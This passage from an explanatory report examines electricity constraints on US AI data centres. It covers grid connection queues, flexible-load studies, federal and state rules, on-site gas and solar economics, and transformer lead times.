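He is right about energy over a whole year, since many power plants sit idle outside the peaks. But the 55-month wait doesn't show that there are enough power plants, because plants stuck in the queue aren't generating. PJM failed to buy enough firm capacity for 2027 to meet its reliability standard, and it says it made the November proposal because neither generation nor transmission is arriving fast enough.

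Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, describes a "mismatch in timing" between technology companies and utilities in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Utilities study each change carefully because thousands of connected parts have to work together on a grid. They also "got out of practice" at building during some 25 years when demand hardly grew. Gramlich doesn't expect widespread blackouts, because utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably. He expects data centres to wait years for full service or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt.

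### Data centres at 19% a year, the grid at 2%

A comparison by the insurance broker Howden makes the mismatch look much larger. Since 2000, power to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year, and grid capacity by 2% (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Even if both percentages are right, they could mislead, because data centres started from a far smaller base than the grid.

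*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) puts American data-centre consumption at 176 TWh in 2023, an average draw of 20 GW. Howden puts data centres at about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, which would be 62 GW if US plants total 1,240 GW. The table uses both starting points.

| Quantity | Size | Yearly growth | Added in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, average draw | 20 GW | 19% | 3.8 GW |
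| US power plants, average output | 490 GW | 2% | 9.8 GW |
| Data centres, at 5% of grid capacity | 62 GW | 19% | 11.8 GW |
| US power plants, nameplate capacity | 1,240 GW | 2% | 24.8 GW |

On either measure, the power plants add more than twice as many gigawatts a year as the data centres. But if both growth rates held, data centres would be adding more than the plants by about 2029 or 2030. Total new demand would overtake new supply sooner, because other new uses such as electric vehicles and factories account for about half of the growth in demand, by Gramlich's estimate.

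The 19% rate is close to the 18% annual growth in Huang and colleagues' figures, which rise from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023. But it fits earlier years badly. Going back from 2023 at 19% a year gives about 3 TWh in 2000, the height of the internet boom. That is an average of less than 0.4 GW for all the country's data centres combined. Howden may have been counting something narrower than total consumption.

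Howden also estimates that, to stay at 5% of grid capacity in 2030, data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from sources outside the grid. That implies total demand of around 190 GW, well above the 132 GW of IT capacity in EPRI's High scenario. Howden considers the result unlikely, and no physical limit requires the share to stay at 5%. If "grid capacity" means the capacity of power plants, as the 5% share suggests, the comparison also can't show whether power lines are keeping up with demand.

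### Fitting new load into the quiet hours

The main alternative to waiting is flexible load. If the 100 MW customer in the earlier example could drop to 50 MW on a few hot afternoons, it might not need the bigger substation.

Norris and colleagues estimated how much flexible load the existing US power system could take. They studied 22 of the largest balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply and demand in each area, which together serve 95% of the country's peak load. For each one, they added a constant new load to every hour of the year. Whenever the total exceeded the seasonal peak that planners had already prepared for, the new load had to cut its use by the excess. They increased the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it would use at full power all year.

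A grid can take on a large new load with little curtailment because demand is near its peak for only a few hours a year. Suppose planners have prepared for a peak of 100 GW, and existing demand is above 95 GW for only 20 hours a year. A constant new load of 5 GW would push demand over the limit only in those hours. If the average excess is 2.5 GW, the new load would have to be cut by 50 GWh a year, or about 0.1% of the 43,800 GWh it would otherwise use.

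| Share of annual energy cut | Equivalent time fully off | New load that fits | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 44 hours | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 88 hours | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

The cuts would span more hours than the second column shows, because most would be partial. In nearly 90% of the hours with cuts, the new load could keep at least half its power. At the 0.5% level, PJM could take 18 GW of the new load, the Midwestern operator MISO 15 GW and Texas 10 GW.

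The study leaves out transmission limits and how quickly power plants can start, stop or change their output. The 76 GW is therefore an estimate of what the power plants could support if the lines could deliver it, and local lines are delaying many data centres. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) similarly criticises such estimates for not showing where on the network the flexibility is needed. Norris and colleagues say their results don't mean the country can stop building peaking plants or expanding the grid.

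### How deep the cuts would have to be

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, November 2026) is a more detailed study that simulated every hour of the year in 16 US regions, with power plants and batteries held at 2024 levels. The model could place each new load in the best region, and it cut that load only when nothing else would balance the grid.

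| New load | Hours with cuts | Separate cuts | Average deepest cut | Regions needing a cut of over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 2 | 1 | 53% | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | 16 | 7 | 79% | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 146 | 33 | 97% | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 459 | 72 | 98% | 15 of 16 |

The first 10 GW needed no cuts, mainly because batteries in California, Texas and the Southwest could discharge at more useful times. The annual energy results nearly match Duke's, with the new load losing about 0.5% of its energy at 100 GW. The studies disagree about how deep and how long the cuts to a data centre would be. A 0.25% cut in annual energy could mean 22 hours with no grid power, or 175 hours at 12.5% below normal. Even at 50 GW, data centres in most regions would have to give up nearly all their grid power for at least one hour a year.

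At the time, the main practical evidence was a trial, cited by Johnson and colleagues, in which an operating AI data centre cut its power use by 25% for three hours. A site can do that by delaying training runs or slowing less urgent work. To draw no power from the grid, it has to shut down or switch to power generated on site.

That may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because many data centres already have diesel generators big enough to carry their whole load. For 50 GW of new load, the generators would run for an average of about 16 hours a year, often well below full power. Air-quality permits may be the harder problem, because they can restrict generators to emergency use. A developer without enough backup would have to buy it, possibly from the same manufacturers whose long delivery times made flexibility attractive.

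The location of new data centres weakens the case more. EPRI's medium forecast has 49 GW of new data-centre peak load by 2030, about the amount that fits comfortably in the model. But developers have announced about 13 GW of that for the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, while the model's allocation there is less than 4 GW. If data centres were built at the announced sites without new power plants, those in the region would face cuts to their power supply in more than 550 hours a year and lose about 2% of their annual energy.

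Johnson and colleagues conclude that the practical national total is about 50 GW, half of the 100 GW claimed by the AI Energy Management Alliance, a coalition that Google, Nvidia and others launched in September 2026. The coalition's members want faster connections, while two of the three researchers work at EPRI, whose utility funders earn money by building equipment. The 50 GW is an upper bound, because a model with 16 regions can't represent local limits such as a county substation with no spare capacity.

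Still, waiting for a connection without cuts can lose a data centre more operating time than the cuts would. Losing 2% of its energy every year for seven years is equivalent to losing about 51 days of full operation, while waiting an extra two years loses 730 days. Even in the South Atlantic, a developer might reasonably take the interruptible connection, provided the local lines can carry the load for the rest of the year.

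### Contracts for interruptible power

In 2022 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, introduced an interim process for large customers who wanted a connection within two years, and proposed letting those able to adjust their demand connect more megawatts. The Californian utility PG&E later started a similar programme called Flex Connect.

Since June 2026, large customers in the region of the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, have been able to take interruptible transmission service for up to seven years while the utility builds the upgrades for full service. SPP also aims to support a decision on a large connection within 90 days.

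In PJM, a large data centre taking full service would probably have to wait until all necessary upgrades are finished, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Data centres beside a power plant can use interim service to connect earlier if they accept interruptions. They can also pay for a fixed amount of grid power smaller than their total demand. PJM's November proposal would extend interim service to other large customers.

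### Federal and state rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate local utilities and their service to customers. A data centre connected to a high-voltage line falls under both, and much of the dispute since 2025 has been about where FERC's authority ends and the states' begins.

| Date | Decision or proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
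|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The Secretary of Energy asks FERC to write rules for large connections | Still open for areas without a regional grid operator |
| December 2025 | FERC orders PJM to set clear terms for data centres beside power plants | PJM has adopted three new kinds of service |
| January 2026 | FERC accepts SPP's 90-day study | Approved |
| June 2026 | FERC approves SPP's interruptible service and PJM's fast track for plants | Approved |
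| 18 June 2026 | FERC orders six regional operators to justify or reform their rules | Operators filed proposals on 16 November |
| October 2026 | FERC rejects most of PJM's plan to cut large customers without matching generation | PJM has filed a new proposal |

The June orders matter less than some headlines implied. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that they don't change any operator's rules by themselves. They also apply only to regional operators, according to the law firm White & Case, which leaves out much of the Southeast and West. FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. But one commissioner warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, Howland (2026)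 reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

FERC's October decision shows how hard it is to make flexibility compulsory. PJM wanted to cut power first to large customers that hadn't brought new generation with them. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. RTO Insider reported that FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted PJM to have the authority to reject large customers. FERC was already considering the same issues in other cases.

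By 16 November, PJM had proposed the combined study, while other operators had focused on flexible customers, customers who bring their own power supply and making costs clearer, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, which would be mid-March 2027. If FERC agrees and the first one-year study starts soon afterwards, customers would get results in 2028. Those who need only modest upgrades could connect by 2030, but those who need a new transmission line probably couldn't.

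States have mostly tried to discourage requests to connect data centres that won't be built. Texas's Senate Bill 6 is one example, and a growing number of states have special tariffs for large customers, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. These tariffs can require a deposit or a minimum payment. A customer that reserves 500 MW and must pay for at least 80% of it pays for 400 MW even if it uses only 100 MW, which makes it expensive to reserve power in several places.

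Utilities already seem to be growing more sceptical of requests. PJM had planned to procure 6,800 MW of new supply to cover data-centre growth. After its utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* reported (Howland, 2026). Engineers can finish studies sooner when the studies include fewer projects that will never be built, although this doesn't speed up the construction of lines.

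### Dublin, Amsterdam, west London, Virginia and Texas

Song and colleagues compare the main data-centre regions.

| Region | Operating | Planned | Time from planning to connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 11,300 MW | 37,500 MW | 7 years |
| Dallas, Texas | 1,800 MW | 10,000 MW | 2.5 years |
| London | 1,290 MW | 1,300 MW | 7 years |
| Dublin | 1,260 MW | 695 MW | not given |
| Amsterdam | 850 MW | 250 MW | 10 years |

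The capacity figures are rough (Dallas and Atlanta have identical figures), and planned capacity includes projects that nobody will build. But long waits evidently haven't driven developers away from Virginia, where planned capacity is more than three times existing capacity. Besides short waits, developers want fibre-optic cables, suitable land and workers. A study for the state legislature's audit commission found that Virginia's electricity demand could double within ten years if nothing held it back, and that supplying even half of the increase would be difficult.

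Grid connections are much faster in Dallas. In 2026, Texas began giving priority to projects that are ready to build. Developers there still compete with hundreds of gigawatts of other requests, so new projects may wait longer than the 2.5 years that past ones did.

In west London, data centres along the M4 motorway used up so much of the local grid's capacity that other customers had to wait. From 2022, some housing developers in Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow were told they might not get an electricity connection until 2037, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). Population growth and electrification also raised demand. Grid operators allocated capacity in order of application, so a data centre that applied first could delay homes for years. Britain has since moved to prioritising the projects most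 ready for construction.

Amsterdam paused new data-centre projects for lack of grid capacity. Since January 2026, the Netherlands has ranked applicants for grid connections by social importance, with housing, hospitals, schools and defence near the front, so a data centre that already has land, money and permits can still wait behind them. Grid operators in Denmark and the Canadian province of Alberta have also paused new applications, according to Song and colleagues.

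Ireland has ended its pause on new data centre connections, but on strict terms. Data centres used 5% of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and existing contracts could take their share to 31% by 2034. New data centres must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the maximum power they could draw from the grid. They must also develop additional renewable supply.

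## Making power on site instead of waiting

A developer who doesn't want to wait seven years for a grid connection in Virginia can build a power plant beside the data centre. The electricity usually costs more than grid power, but the chips can start running years earlier. Developers care far more about how soon they get electricity than about its price, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. When Elon Musk's xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented mobile gas generators.

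The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility meter. Some sites have no grid connection at all. More often, the plant runs the data centre until the utility delivers a connection and then becomes the backup, according to the SemiAnalysis article *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A site can also use its own plant and the grid together permanently. A 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of its own generation might take only a 250 MW connection, which is easier for a crowded grid to supply.

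### What a year of waiting costs

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 GPUs and a design load of about 131 MW, the most its power supply must be able to deliver. If an hour of one chip's work is worth $2, a year's delay forgoes:

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 = $1.75 billion

Running at 131 MW all year would take about 1.15 TWh, which costs $57 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and $115 million at 10 cents. Even at 30 cents, on-site power would cost $230 million a year more than grid power at 10 cents, about an eighth of what the delay costs.

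The 131 MW figure comes from Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, published in November. They value a chip-hour at $2.40, the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip in a May 2025 index, which raises the cost of a year's delay to $2.1 billion. They treat $2.40 as the minimum value of a chip-hour for most AI companies, because a company that gets less from an hour of a chip's use would do better to rent the chip out.

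### Four power supplies for the same data centre

Newkirk and colleagues compared a grid connection with three off-grid designs: gas turbines with diesel backup, solar panels and batteries on alternating current, and the same on direct current. They divided the continental US into 4,317 hexagons and looked for the cheapest version of each off-grid design in each hexagon.

The demand side of the model is hourly. It starts from measurements of H100 servers during training and adds cooling according to the local weather. Each off-grid design has to meet the full load in at least 99% of the hours in a year, so no design can look cheap by being unreliable. The researchers then calculate a speed-adjusted cost:

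cost per kWh = (building costs + running costs + value of computing lost before start-up) ÷ energy delivered

They discount future costs and future energy at 7% a year.

If lost computing is not counted, grid power is generally the cheapest option, and gas is cheaper than solar for large data centres in most places. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, off-grid solar costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour on direct current and 33 cents on alternating current, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston.

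Direct current is cheaper because solar panels, batteries and chips all use it. The design needs no inverters to convert it to alternating current and loses less energy, which saves an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18%. The cost of solar power depends more on the worst cloudy spell than on total sunshine, because the batteries have to last through that spell. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and 61 cents in California.

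Adding the value of lost computing changes the ranking.

| Power supply | Assumed time to start | Cheapest in | Cheapest in, if gas takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 2 years | 84.9% of locations | 55.6% |
| Solar and batteries, alternating current | 2 years | none | none |
| Gas turbines with diesel backup | 4 years | almost none | 35.2% |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years, by state | about 15% | 9.2% |

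By a rough calculation, solar has to be about a year faster than the grid to justify its higher price. If the 100,000-GPU data centre draws an average of 100 MW, paying 27 cents for solar power instead of 5.5 cents for grid power costs it about $190 million more a year. At a 7% discount rate, 25 years of that premium are worth about $2.2 billion up front, close to the $2.1 billion lost in one year's delay. Grid power is the better choice in East Texas, where the study puts the wait at three years and the price below 6 cents, but solar usually is where the grid takes four or five years.

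Many developers would pay the premium for only a few years, because they plan to connect to the grid later. The study compares plants that stay off the grid for their whole lives, so it doesn't cover this option. For temporary power, generators on trailers are probably a better fit than solar farms, because they can move to another site afterwards.

### What the 85% depends on

The percentages are shares of land area, so an empty stretch of Nevada counts as much as an equal area of northern Virginia. They don't mean that solar would be the best choice for 85% of data centres.

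They also depend on the value of a chip-hour. At the median location, solar becomes a better choice than the grid once a chip-hour is worth $1.61. That threshold ranges from under $1 in the sunniest regions to over $4 in the cloudiest. A company loses the full $2.40 only if the delay leaves its chips idle. If it can install them in another building with power, it loses little more than the cost of the space.

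A company that hasn't bought its chips yet can also delay the purchase, and it might get better chips for the same money. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and lasts five years. Delaying the purchase then saves about 90 cents per chip-hour, which reduces the net loss from waiting to about $1.50 per chip-hour. At that level, waiting for the grid would be a better choice than solar in slightly more than half of the locations.

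Spare buildings with power are scarce, however. CSIS reports that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already have, which makes the full rental price more realistic for them. That price becomes less realistic if chips become scarcer than power. A solar plant ready in month 24 has no advantage over a gas plant ready in month 36 if the chips arrive in month 36.

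The assumed build times could be too long or too short. Newkirk and colleagues had no systematic data on how long large customers wait for the grid, so they used the waits of power plants instead. For gas, they allow three years for the turbine to arrive and then about another year to finish the plant. They leave out reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders much as a car engine burns petrol, and fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Developers buy both to avoid the wait for large turbines, so the study's three-year gas case may be closer to what developers can achieve.

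The direct-current design has risks. Some of the equipment that protects it against electrical faults isn't sold commercially yet, and most electricians have trained on alternating current. The two-year estimate also relies on existing battery suppliers. If trade restrictions cut off the supply, an expert the researchers consulted thought it would take 18 to 36 months to set up new production.

Solar panels also need land, which the researchers estimate at 4.17 acres per megawatt. One of their designs, in southern California, is a data centre with 50,000 GPUs and a design load of 65.3 MW. Its 447 MW of panels would cover about 1,860 acres. At the same ratio, a design load of 1 GW would need about 28,500 acres, or 45 square miles. The whole Stargate Abilene campus covers 875 acres. The price of land hardly changes the study's results, but the model assumes that developers can acquire it without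 delay, and two years seems optimistic for 45 square miles.

So far, developers have mostly chosen gas. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes the role of renewables in on-site power as extremely limited, because they need more land than gas and can't produce power on demand.

### Whether money can remove the bottleneck

Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, mainly because AI companies can pay far more for electricity than they do now and so can use sources that would be too expensive for most customers. Their newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, is part of Epoch AI's *AI energy use* collection.

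Each H100 uses roughly 1 kWh an hour, including the rest of the server and cooling, according to figures from Newkirk and colleagues. Raising the price of power from 5.5 to 27 cents per kWh therefore adds about 22 cents to the cost of running a chip for an hour, which rents for $2.40. An AI company can absorb this fivefold increase in its electricity price, which an aluminium smelter couldn't afford.

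Holbrook and colleagues estimate a much higher margin. By their figures, a power plant for 1 GW of off-grid IT load costs about $5 billion, and selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, so the plant costs less than three weeks of revenue. The $100 billion looks like a best case, since much of a company's computing goes to research and training that earn nothing directly. At the H100 rental price, a gigawatt of IT load brings in about $20 billion a year, and the plant costs about three months of revenue.

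High prices have already attracted suppliers. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data-centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. The 22 include makers of engines as small as 0.5 MW. This is good evidence for Epoch AI's view, because the extra money is bringing in equipment that large power plants wouldn't have used.

But paying more helps the whole industry only where suppliers can produce more in time. If factories have already sold their large turbines through 2029, a higher bid mostly moves one buyer ahead of another. Money also has limited influence on permit hearings and gas pipeline routes. Epoch AI's argument seems right about price but too optimistic about how soon all this equipment can be running.

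### What can hold up an on-site plant

An off-grid plant needs money much earlier than a grid connection does. A developer used to be able to secure a credible site, even a very large one, for a few million dollars. Off-grid developers have to put down deposits on equipment, often before they have a customer. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem: lenders want a signed customer, the customer wants a believable schedule, and the developer can't offer that schedule without money for deposits.

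On-site gas plants also need air permits. US regulators calculate how much of each pollutant a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. Above 250 tons, most gas plants without a steam turbine face a full federal review, with air-quality modelling and public comment. By law, regulators must decide within a year of receiving a complete application. A 1 GW plant running at full power produces 8.76 TWh a year, so to stay below 250 tons it would have to emit no more than about 0.06 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. A developer can also get under the limit by accepting a legal cap on running hours or fuel, but that doesn't suit a plant that has to run constantly.

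Some companies build their power plants in a state with more lenient permitting. xAI's Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred metres from the border, and its power plant is across it in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because it classed them as temporary. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant there with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

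A gas plant also needs a pipeline, though trucks can bring compressed gas to the site until the pipeline is ready. Pipeline problems have delayed Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in New Mexico. Permit delays also made its developers switch to fuel cells, which pollute less. Permits forced the same switch at the Nebius campus in New Jersey.

Reliability is harder to achieve without a grid connection. According to Holbrook and colleagues, some projects plan for 99% or 99.9% uptime while off the grid, which means up to 88 or 9 hours a year, respectively, without full power. Newkirk and colleagues find that going beyond 99.9% isn't worth the cost anywhere if lost computing is the only concern. But they modelled training, and a customer whose agent stops in the middle of a task may be less willing to accept outages. Large training runs can also upset a small power system, because thousands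 of servers change their power use together within milliseconds. Batteries can smooth out these changes, and S&P Global (2026) lists xAI's Colossus sites and Stargate Abilene among the data centres that have batteries running or under construction.

Fuel prices matter less than they would for an ordinary power company. In the study's smaller gas plants, a $1 rise in the price of gas per million British thermal units adds about 1.2 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour and roughly the same amount to a $2.40 chip-hour.

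The emissions are more serious. BloombergNEF estimates that if developers build every gas plant announced for US data centres, the plants will emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. It puts the increase at 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions, but the sector emits roughly 1.4 billion tonnes a year, so 345 million would be nearer a quarter. BloombergNEF probably subtracted what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centres. Owners may also keep running "temporary" plants after they connect to the grid, because they have already paid for them.

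### How much is running, ordered and planned

Very little of the announced capacity is running. Early in 2026, data centres worldwide had about 2 GW of on-site gas power, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Most of it belonged to xAI, whose two Colossus sites have 1.5 GW of turbines, according to *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks American power and data-centre projects.

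Thomas (2026) reports in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that US operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October, and that capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US IT load by the end of the year.

The totals for planned plants are far larger and vary more. The highest is from Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, an analysis for the research group Global Energy Monitor. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports a later count by BloombergNEF and warns that the count isn't a forecast.

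| Source | Date in 2026 | Area | Under construction | Total planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | March | World | about 7.5 GW | 114 GW |
| Thomas | June | US | not given | about 90 GW |
| Martos | August | US | 16.9 GW | 189 GW |
| Thomas | October | US | about four times June's | over 100 GW |
| EconoTimes | November | World | not given | 181 GW, of which 165 GW in the US |

Only 9% of the capacity that Martos counted was under construction. Equipment orders come between announcement and construction. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centres, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. A binding order is much better evidence than an announcement, but a project can still fail after its equipment is ordered. Some buyers have begun reselling turbines from failed projects.

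The projects below range from plants in daily use to ones that are still only planned. The details come from Holbrook and colleagues, Cleanview's Thomas, Cleanview's project tracker and, for the last row, Industrial Info Resources.

| Data centre | On-site power | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis area | Gas turbines | Running |
| Novva, West Jordan, Utah | Gas engines | Running |
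| OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas | Over 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each | About to start in September |
| Meta, Ohio (Socrates North plant) | 22 gas turbines and engines, 278 MW | Under construction |
| Google, Wyoming | 900 MW of fuel cells and over 1 GW of gas turbines | Planned |
| Pacifico, GW Ranch expansion | About 5.3 GW of gas plants | Early planning |

The engines at Shackelford County total at least 2.1 GW for an IT load of 1.4 GW. The surplus covers cooling and lets the site keep running while some engines are being repaired. If other sites need 30% to 70% more capacity than their demand, as the IEA estimates, the 75 GW on order could supply about 44 to 58 GW of data centres. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to at least double each year for several years. Doubling from 3 GW every year would give 48 GW at the end of 2030, so delivering today's orders by then would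 take four years of very fast growth.

### Howden's 110 GW and laws on bringing power

In Howden's calculation, data centres would need about 110 GW of off-grid power in 2030, roughly twice what today's orders could supply. This shortfall supports Howden's own view that the figure is unlikely.

Goldman Sachs expected on-site plants to meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data-centre demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). Applied to the bank's later forecast of 63 GW of new US data-centre capacity between 2025 and 2030, that share would be 16 to 21 GW. Orders have grown quickly since then, so the share may be too low. On-site capacity of 20 to 50 GW looks more plausible than 110 GW.

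Governments could push the figure up. Arshad reports that some US states now require data centres to bring their own power, and Delaware acted in August 2026. These rules can help protect other customers from shortages and higher bills, but they also increase demand on the same turbine and engine factories.

Some rules let a data centre bring its own power while staying on the grid, by paying for enough new generation elsewhere to offset its demand. BloombergNEF finds that this can speed up a connection, but that in many US regions a developer can meet the requirement with a new gas plant. Ireland's rules are also likely to encourage gas plants, though developers there must match 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable energy.

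Data centres that take power from an existing plant can leave less for everyone else, so Texas has a separate rule requiring regulators to review many of these deals. By May 2026 they had approved two, including one between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County. In both cases, if the grid operator needs the power, the data centre must cut its use or switch to backup within 30 minutes so that the plant's full output can go to the grid.

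## Transformers, cables and steel

A developer who builds a power plant beside a data centre may avoid the wait for a new transmission line, but still has to buy transformers, switchgear and cable. Published wait times for large transformers range from about one to four years. Steel for transformers and steel for buildings are not equally scarce.

### From the transmission line to the rack

Power typically reaches a large campus at more than 100,000 volts, while the processors run at about one volt. Circuit breakers at the site's substation can cut off the incoming line in a fault, and large power transformers lower the voltage. In the conventional layout that Newkirk and colleagues describe, cables carry the power around the campus at 34,500 volts. Switchgear directs it to each building, smaller transformers lower it to 480 volts, and power supplies near the chips reduce it to about one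 volt. The same network feeds the chillers and pumps, with diesel generators as backup. An on-site gas plant needs large transformers too, because its generators produce power at only 13,000 to 19,000 volts.

Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and one MVA of capacity can carry roughly one megawatt. A 1 GW campus therefore needs at least seven 160 MVA transformers, plus spares. It also needs more than 330 small transformers, one for each 3-megawatt load centre. These are usually pad-mounted, meaning they sit in a steel cabinet on a concrete base.

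### How long buyers wait

Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives average waits in weeks from the day the supplier receives the order. The consultancy prepared it with American Clean Power, a trade group whose members buy a lot of this equipment. The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) draws on a 2024 survey of leading companies in the industry. Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026) gives a normal range of waits for large transformers before the shortage. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) has the most recent market figures.

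| Equipment | Before the shortage | Longest average reported | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 7 to 14 months | 138 weeks, early 2025 | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest, May 2026 |
| Step-up transformers for power plants | not given | 148 weeks, early 2025 | 143 weeks, mid-2025 |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers | not given | about 75 weeks, all pad-mounted types | 46 weeks, mid-2025 |
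| Switchgear | not given | 47 weeks, early 2025 | 44 weeks, mid-2025 |
| High-voltage cable | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years, 2024 | 2 to 3 years, 2024 |
| Ordinary wire and cable | not given | 14 weeks, mid-2025 | 14 weeks, mid-2025 |

The 75-week figure comes from an earlier Wood Mackenzie article, *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. The wait for three-phase pad-mounted units had fallen to 30 weeks by early 2025, then rose to 46 in a single quarter. Waits this volatile are hard to plan around, even when they are much shorter than those for large transformers.

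Wood Mackenzie estimated that US demand in 2025 exceeded supply by 20% for high-voltage circuit breakers and 30% for medium-voltage ones. Breaker prices had risen 47% since 2021. Newkirk and colleagues report that backlogs for high-voltage breakers often last several years. Wood Mackenzie's averages don't cover diesel generators or chillers, so it is harder to tell how often those delay a project.

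### Why the figures for large transformers differ

The most quoted wait for a power transformer is 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. That was Wood Mackenzie's average for the second quarter of 2025, but *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) still gave it as the current average more than a year later.

The four-year wait for a large transformer is a maximum. The IEA found that buyers needed "up to four years" to secure one. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, cites a similar maximum from the consultancy PwC. The head of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, spoke of waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). The IEA survey also reports waits of more than five years, but for direct-current cables, which few data centres need.

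Transformer size explains much of the difference in lead times. Rystad Energy gives a threshold of 12 months for most power transformers and 24 for the largest, while Fayyaz gives 36 to 48 months only for some specialised units. A data centre that can use several mid-sized transformers instead of a few very large ones may get them sooner.

Sources also start counting at different points. The IEA includes the months a buyer spends choosing a supplier and agreeing a specification. Patrick Tarver, a broker, counts from the buyer's approval of the initial drawings, and told POWER for *Transformers in 2026* that he could deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of that date. He says there is no shortage and that utilities' lists of approved suppliers keep out companies that could deliver sooner. He adds 12% to 15% to the factory price, so he gains if buyers believe him.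 But his delivery estimate isn't far from Rystad's threshold for most units, and approving more suppliers would probably help some buyers, though less with the largest transformers, which fewer factories can build.

The wait also depends on the customer. A company that reserved factory time in 2024 may receive a transformer long before a newcomer who pays the same price. Suppliers may also miss the waits they quote. If a supplier quoted 128 weeks in December 2026, nobody would know until about May 2029 whether it had delivered on time.

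To have a transformer by the end of 2030, a utility could order as late as July 2028 if delivery takes 128 weeks, but would have to order by the end of 2026 if it takes four years. In either case, the utility would still have to install the transformer after it arrives.

### How a queue can grow while deliveries rise

A lead time measures the wait for a new order. It doesn't measure how many transformers the factories produce. If a factory takes orders in sequence, the wait is roughly:

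wait = orders in the backlog ÷ deliveries per year

Suppose a factory starts with a backlog of 100 transformers and delivers 100 a year.

| Year | New orders | Deliveries | Backlog at year's end | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 months |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 180 | 18 months |
| 3 | 220 | 150 | 250 | 20 months |
| 4 | 170 | 200 | 220 | 13 months |

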